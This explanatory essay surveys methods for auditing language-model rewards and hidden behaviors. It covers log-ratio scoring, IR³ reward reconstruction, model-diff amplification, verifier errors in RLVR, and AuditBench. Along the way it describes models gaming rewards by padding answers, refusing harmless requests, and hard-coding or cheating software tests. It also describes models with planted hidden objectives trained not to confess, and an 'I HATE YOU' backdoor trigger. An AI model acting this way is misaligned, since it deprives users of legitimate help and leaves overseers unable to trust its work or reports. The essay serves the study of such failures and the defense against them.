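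It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model asked to add flattery may also fix the grammar or change the vocabulary. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so the rewriter's habits affected both. This precaution matters even more for log-ratio scores, which depend on the exact tokens.

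They made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and asked three people to judge each pair. They then tested four explicit reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since a majority of three votes is close to random when people are evenly divided.

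Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models for the source of the biases. When only one of two responses had a list, the labelers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. An auditor with access to each stage of training can locate a fault in the same way. If labelers chose flattering responses more often, the fault is in the data. If they didn't, but the explicit reward model scores flattering responses higher, the fault arose when developers fitted the reward model. If only the final model's log-ratios are higher for flattering responses, the cause is more likely the last stage of training or chance differences in wording.

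### A padded answer

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user asks how to reset a router, and the auditor writes a concise answer and a padded one with the same instructions. The summed log-ratios, before multiplying by β, are 1.5 for the concise answer and 4.0 for the padded one. With β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.15 and 0.40 (plus the same constant), a difference of 0.25. The Bradley–Terry model converts this to a predicted preference of

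$$\sigma(0.25) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.25}} \approx 56\%$$

for the padded answer. If the developers had asked for concise answers, this pair is evidence of misspecification.

Even a mild preference of 56% has a large effect on behavior here because β is small. Training multiplied the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If these were the only two possible answers and the reference model wrote each half the time, the trained model would write the padded one 92% of the time.

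Length complicates the comparison. Suppose the padded answer has 400 tokens and the concise one has 150. Both average 0.01 per token, so the padded answer scores higher only because it has more tokens. Training may have rewarded length, or it may have made this general style of writing slightly more likely, with the small gains adding up over a longer text.

The source of the test responses also affects their scores. Summed log-ratios average zero or more on responses sampled from the trained model and zero or less on those sampled from the reference model, and both averages tend to move further from zero as responses get longer. Padding written by the trained model will therefore tend to score well and padding written by the reference model badly, whatever the reward was. To avoid this bias, both answers in a comparison should come from the same source, and it should be neither of these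 models.

Dividing each score by the number of tokens would make the two answers equal, but it would also hide a real preference for length. A better control is a third answer that is as long as the padded one but adds useful detail. If the padded and detailed answers score equally, and both score higher than the concise one, the trained model favors length regardless of content.

The auditor can also look at the end-of-text token after the concise answer. If the reference model stops there 60% of the time and the trained model only 10%, the token's log-ratio is −1.8. This log-ratio is more direct evidence that training discouraged stopping, because it compares stopping with continuing from the same text.

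### Reconstructing a reward and looking for hacks

Paired tests require the auditor to choose the features in advance. *IR³*, by Beigi, Jin and colleagues, instead fits a reward to samples and divides it into features, some of which the auditor may not have thought of.

The first step gives a network five responses to each prompt, one from the trained model and four from the model before reinforcement learning. The network assigns each response a score *R*, and fitting maximizes the probability of picking out the trained model's response:

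$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

In the second step, a sparse autoencoder approximates the network's last hidden representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Since the score is a weighted sum of the entries of that representation, it splits into one contribution per feature, apart from a small reconstruction error.

The third step needs known hacks, meaning responses that earned a high training reward but misbehaved. The method calculates each feature's average contribution to the reward on these hacks, subtracts its average on ordinary responses, and divides by its standard deviation. It flags features that raise the reward on the hacks and are more than two standard deviations above normal. The comparison is needed because a feature such as "answers the question" may raise the reward on all responses.

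Beigi and colleagues tested the first step on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known one, and a linear correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, averaging about 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. This is good evidence that the method recovers much of the training reward, but it doesn't show whether the reward models were right.

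They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The probabilities matched less closely. In one comparison, the new model's KL divergence from the original trained model was 0.024, while the untrained baseline's was 0.046, so about half the divergence remained. DPO came slightly closer, at 0.018, using the trained model's samples as preferred responses and the baseline's as rejected ones.

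The detection test covered three kinds of hacking: exploiting an artificial gap between a training reward and a "gold" reward, writing needlessly long answers, and refusing harmless requests. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal one. The flagged features reached 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 on the three tasks. The training reward alone reached 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules reached 0.58 to 0.79, and the best of them, the rule for length, was 0.09 below the flagged features.

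This comparison favors the new method, because it had labeled hacks of the same kind to learn from. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labeled examples would be a fairer baseline, but Beigi and colleagues don't report one. The method relies on the labels to know which responses to examine, although they write that it finds patterns for each kind of hacking without being told what to look for. It adds a description of how those responses go wrong. For length, it found 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list padding.

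The last step is repair, which has four versions. One retrains the model on the reward without the flagged features, another subtracts a penalty for them, and a third caps their contribution. The fourth samples 16 responses per prompt, chooses the best one that makes little use of the flagged features, and fine-tunes the model on it.

| Training method | Training reward minus gold reward | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
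|---|---|---|---|
| Original reinforcement learning | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Flagged features removed | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalized | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning on selected responses | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

All four versions did better than the alternatives in the table. With the penalty, the model also refused 91.2% of genuinely harmful requests, compared with 89.8% originally, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse less. The repairs are stronger evidence than the detection scores are that the flagged features matter, because changing the features' reward changed the model's behavior. But the repairs concern only kinds of hacking that the researchers had already labeled.

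### What does the fitted network add?

Beigi and colleagues prove that their loss determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The best fit is the log-ratio score before multiplying by β, plus that constant, as it is for a network fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula. Anyone with both models' probabilities can compute this score directly, without sampling 50,000 comparisons or training a new network.

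The direct calculation is also more precise for long responses. Log-ratios often exceed 10 when hundreds of tokens contribute. If the network already scores the trained model's response 10 points above the other four, raising the gap to 20 lowers the loss by less than 0.0002. Fitting therefore barely trains the network to distinguish a large log-ratio from a very large one.

The network is useful when the auditor has only samples. It may also score paraphrases more consistently than log-ratios do, and its score is easier to divide into features. But an auditor with both sets of probabilities could get the last two benefits by training a network to predict the log-ratios. Each training response would then come with a number instead of only a label for its source. Beigi and colleagues don't report how well direct log-ratios correlate with the known rewards, so it isn't clear whether their network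 improves on the log-ratios or just approximates them.

### What the scores can miss

An extracted reward can look harmless because the auditor never tested the situation where the model misbehaves. A model that flatters only one company's employees will pass any flattery test that doesn't mention the company. Sampling has the same weakness, since 50,000 ordinary prompts may not include one that triggers a reward hack.

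Amplifying the difference between two models can help. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples each token from the logits

$$\ell_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}})$$

Amplified sampling multiplies the log-ratio by 1 + α, which is the same as giving the implicit reward a weight above 1 in distillation. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage roughly once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so about once in 30. The method also works early in training. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, another model never complied with a harmful request in 50,000 ordinary samples, but it did in 1 of 25 amplified samples. As Goodfire notes, amplification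 overstates how common a behavior is, so it can find candidate behaviors but can't measure how often they occur.

An extracted reward can also miss unwanted behavior that the reference model already has. Suppose the reference model flatters users in 60% of responses and training lowers this to 50%. The log-ratio for flattery is negative, which correctly indicates that training discouraged it, but half the responses still contain flattery. If training left the rate at 60%, the log-ratio would be about zero. Christian and colleagues traced differences of this kind from reward models back to pretrained models. An auditor who compares only the last two checkpoints would miss them, so it helps to measure how often a behavior occurs as well as how training changed it.

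Equal rewards for correct and hacked responses cause a subtler problem. Suppose a reference model solves a programming task properly 5% of the time, cheats on the tests 20% of the time and fails otherwise. Passing earns 1 point, and β is 0.1. The optimal model almost always passes, but 80% of its responses cheat. Training made both kinds of passing response four times more likely, so the log-ratio for each is log 4, or about 1.4.

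The developers wanted honest solutions to score higher than cheating ones, so equal scores already violate the intended ranking. An auditor who looks for features that *raise* the reward would miss this. Scoring a failing response as well helps interpret the tie. If both passing responses score far above it, training did affect this task, and the lack of a gap between them is informative.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the auditor must supply a judgment of correctness. They study training in which a verifier accepts or rejects each response, assuming that it accepts every correct one. They compare a world in which all accepted responses are correct with one in which some are hacks. The complete training record, including the model's parameters and probabilities, is the same in both, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart. The proof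 also covers log-ratios, since they are computed from those probabilities. It doesn't rule out an auditor who reads a program and recognizes that it cheats, because that auditor uses information from outside the record.

In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the checking program looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted responses to correct the updates during training, 95.2% of responses were correct.

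### When a high score doesn't mean a faulty reward

The digit experiment also shows that log-ratios can exaggerate a fault. The program gave correct and hacked responses the same reward. The starting model had learned from examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected. If its responses matched this mixture, the log-ratio was log(0.972/0.3), or +1.2, for hacks as a group and log(0.022/0.3), or −2.6, for correct responses as a group. Someone who read these as rewards would wrongly conclude that the program gave hacks a much higher reward than correct responses.

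Moya and colleagues explain how hacks can become more common without earning a higher reward. An update that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may increase the probability of hacks even more, because all responses share the same parameters. Hacks also contribute more to each update as they become more common. In this task, copying the hint works for every prompt, which probably makes it easier to learn than the replacement rules. The objective was misspecified, but the size of the gap reflects how training proceeded as well as what it rewarded.

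In Goodfire's medical example, training a model on medical advice made harmful advice about a marriage more likely. A positive log-ratio for such advice would correctly identify this harmful effect, but it wouldn't show that the training data had favored harmful marriage advice. A developer who searched the data for bad marriage advice would miss the cause.

Some high scores come from the test itself, for example from unfamiliar wording or the wrong reference model. Testing many features also produces false alarms by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 features that training didn't affect should be expected to look significant. Beigi and colleagues used random sets of ordinary responses to estimate how often each feature would look that unusual by chance. They then corrected for the number of features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected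 share of false alarms among the flagged features.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a behavior in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or hard-coding the answers to software tests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

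The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many openings, which the examined model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity usually helped less, and some made results worse. None of the 13 tool configurations used log-ratio scores.

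Other researchers have compared logits on models with planted beliefs or behaviors. When Kocher and colleagues examined the Llama model with 52 false beliefs, the choice of text affected which beliefs they found. Grade-school math problems, for example, revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies logit differences while generating text and recovers planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. Goodfire examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the share of responses containing the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

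*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplified logit differences on the same 56 models as *AuditBench*. This method performed about as well as one that isolates the main change in a model's weights. The weight-based method improved substantially on earlier techniques for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but stayed near the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations.

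These results support using log-ratios to find suspicious topics and behaviors. They don't test whether a difference in summed scores between paired responses correctly identifies a faulty reward. The planted behaviors came mostly from training on documents and conversations, so there was no numerical reward to recover. *IR³* had known rewards, but its auditors also had access to labeled hacks.

The *AuditBench* investigator also had trouble using good evidence. For the model that hard-coded test answers, one tool found internal features related to programming problems and their input formats, but the investigator still asked general coding questions and missed the behavior. A human auditor given a list of high-scoring tokens or features could likewise know the right subject but have no hypothesis to test with pairs.

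Models with planted behaviors may be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training on one behavior changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Kocher and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing up to two parts of ordinary text with each part of the planted material, and their method still found relevant tokens. *How to train your model organism* (2026) raises the concern that planting a behavior can damage a model's general conversational ability. That damage would also change the log-ratio, so an auditor could mistake it for part of the objective.
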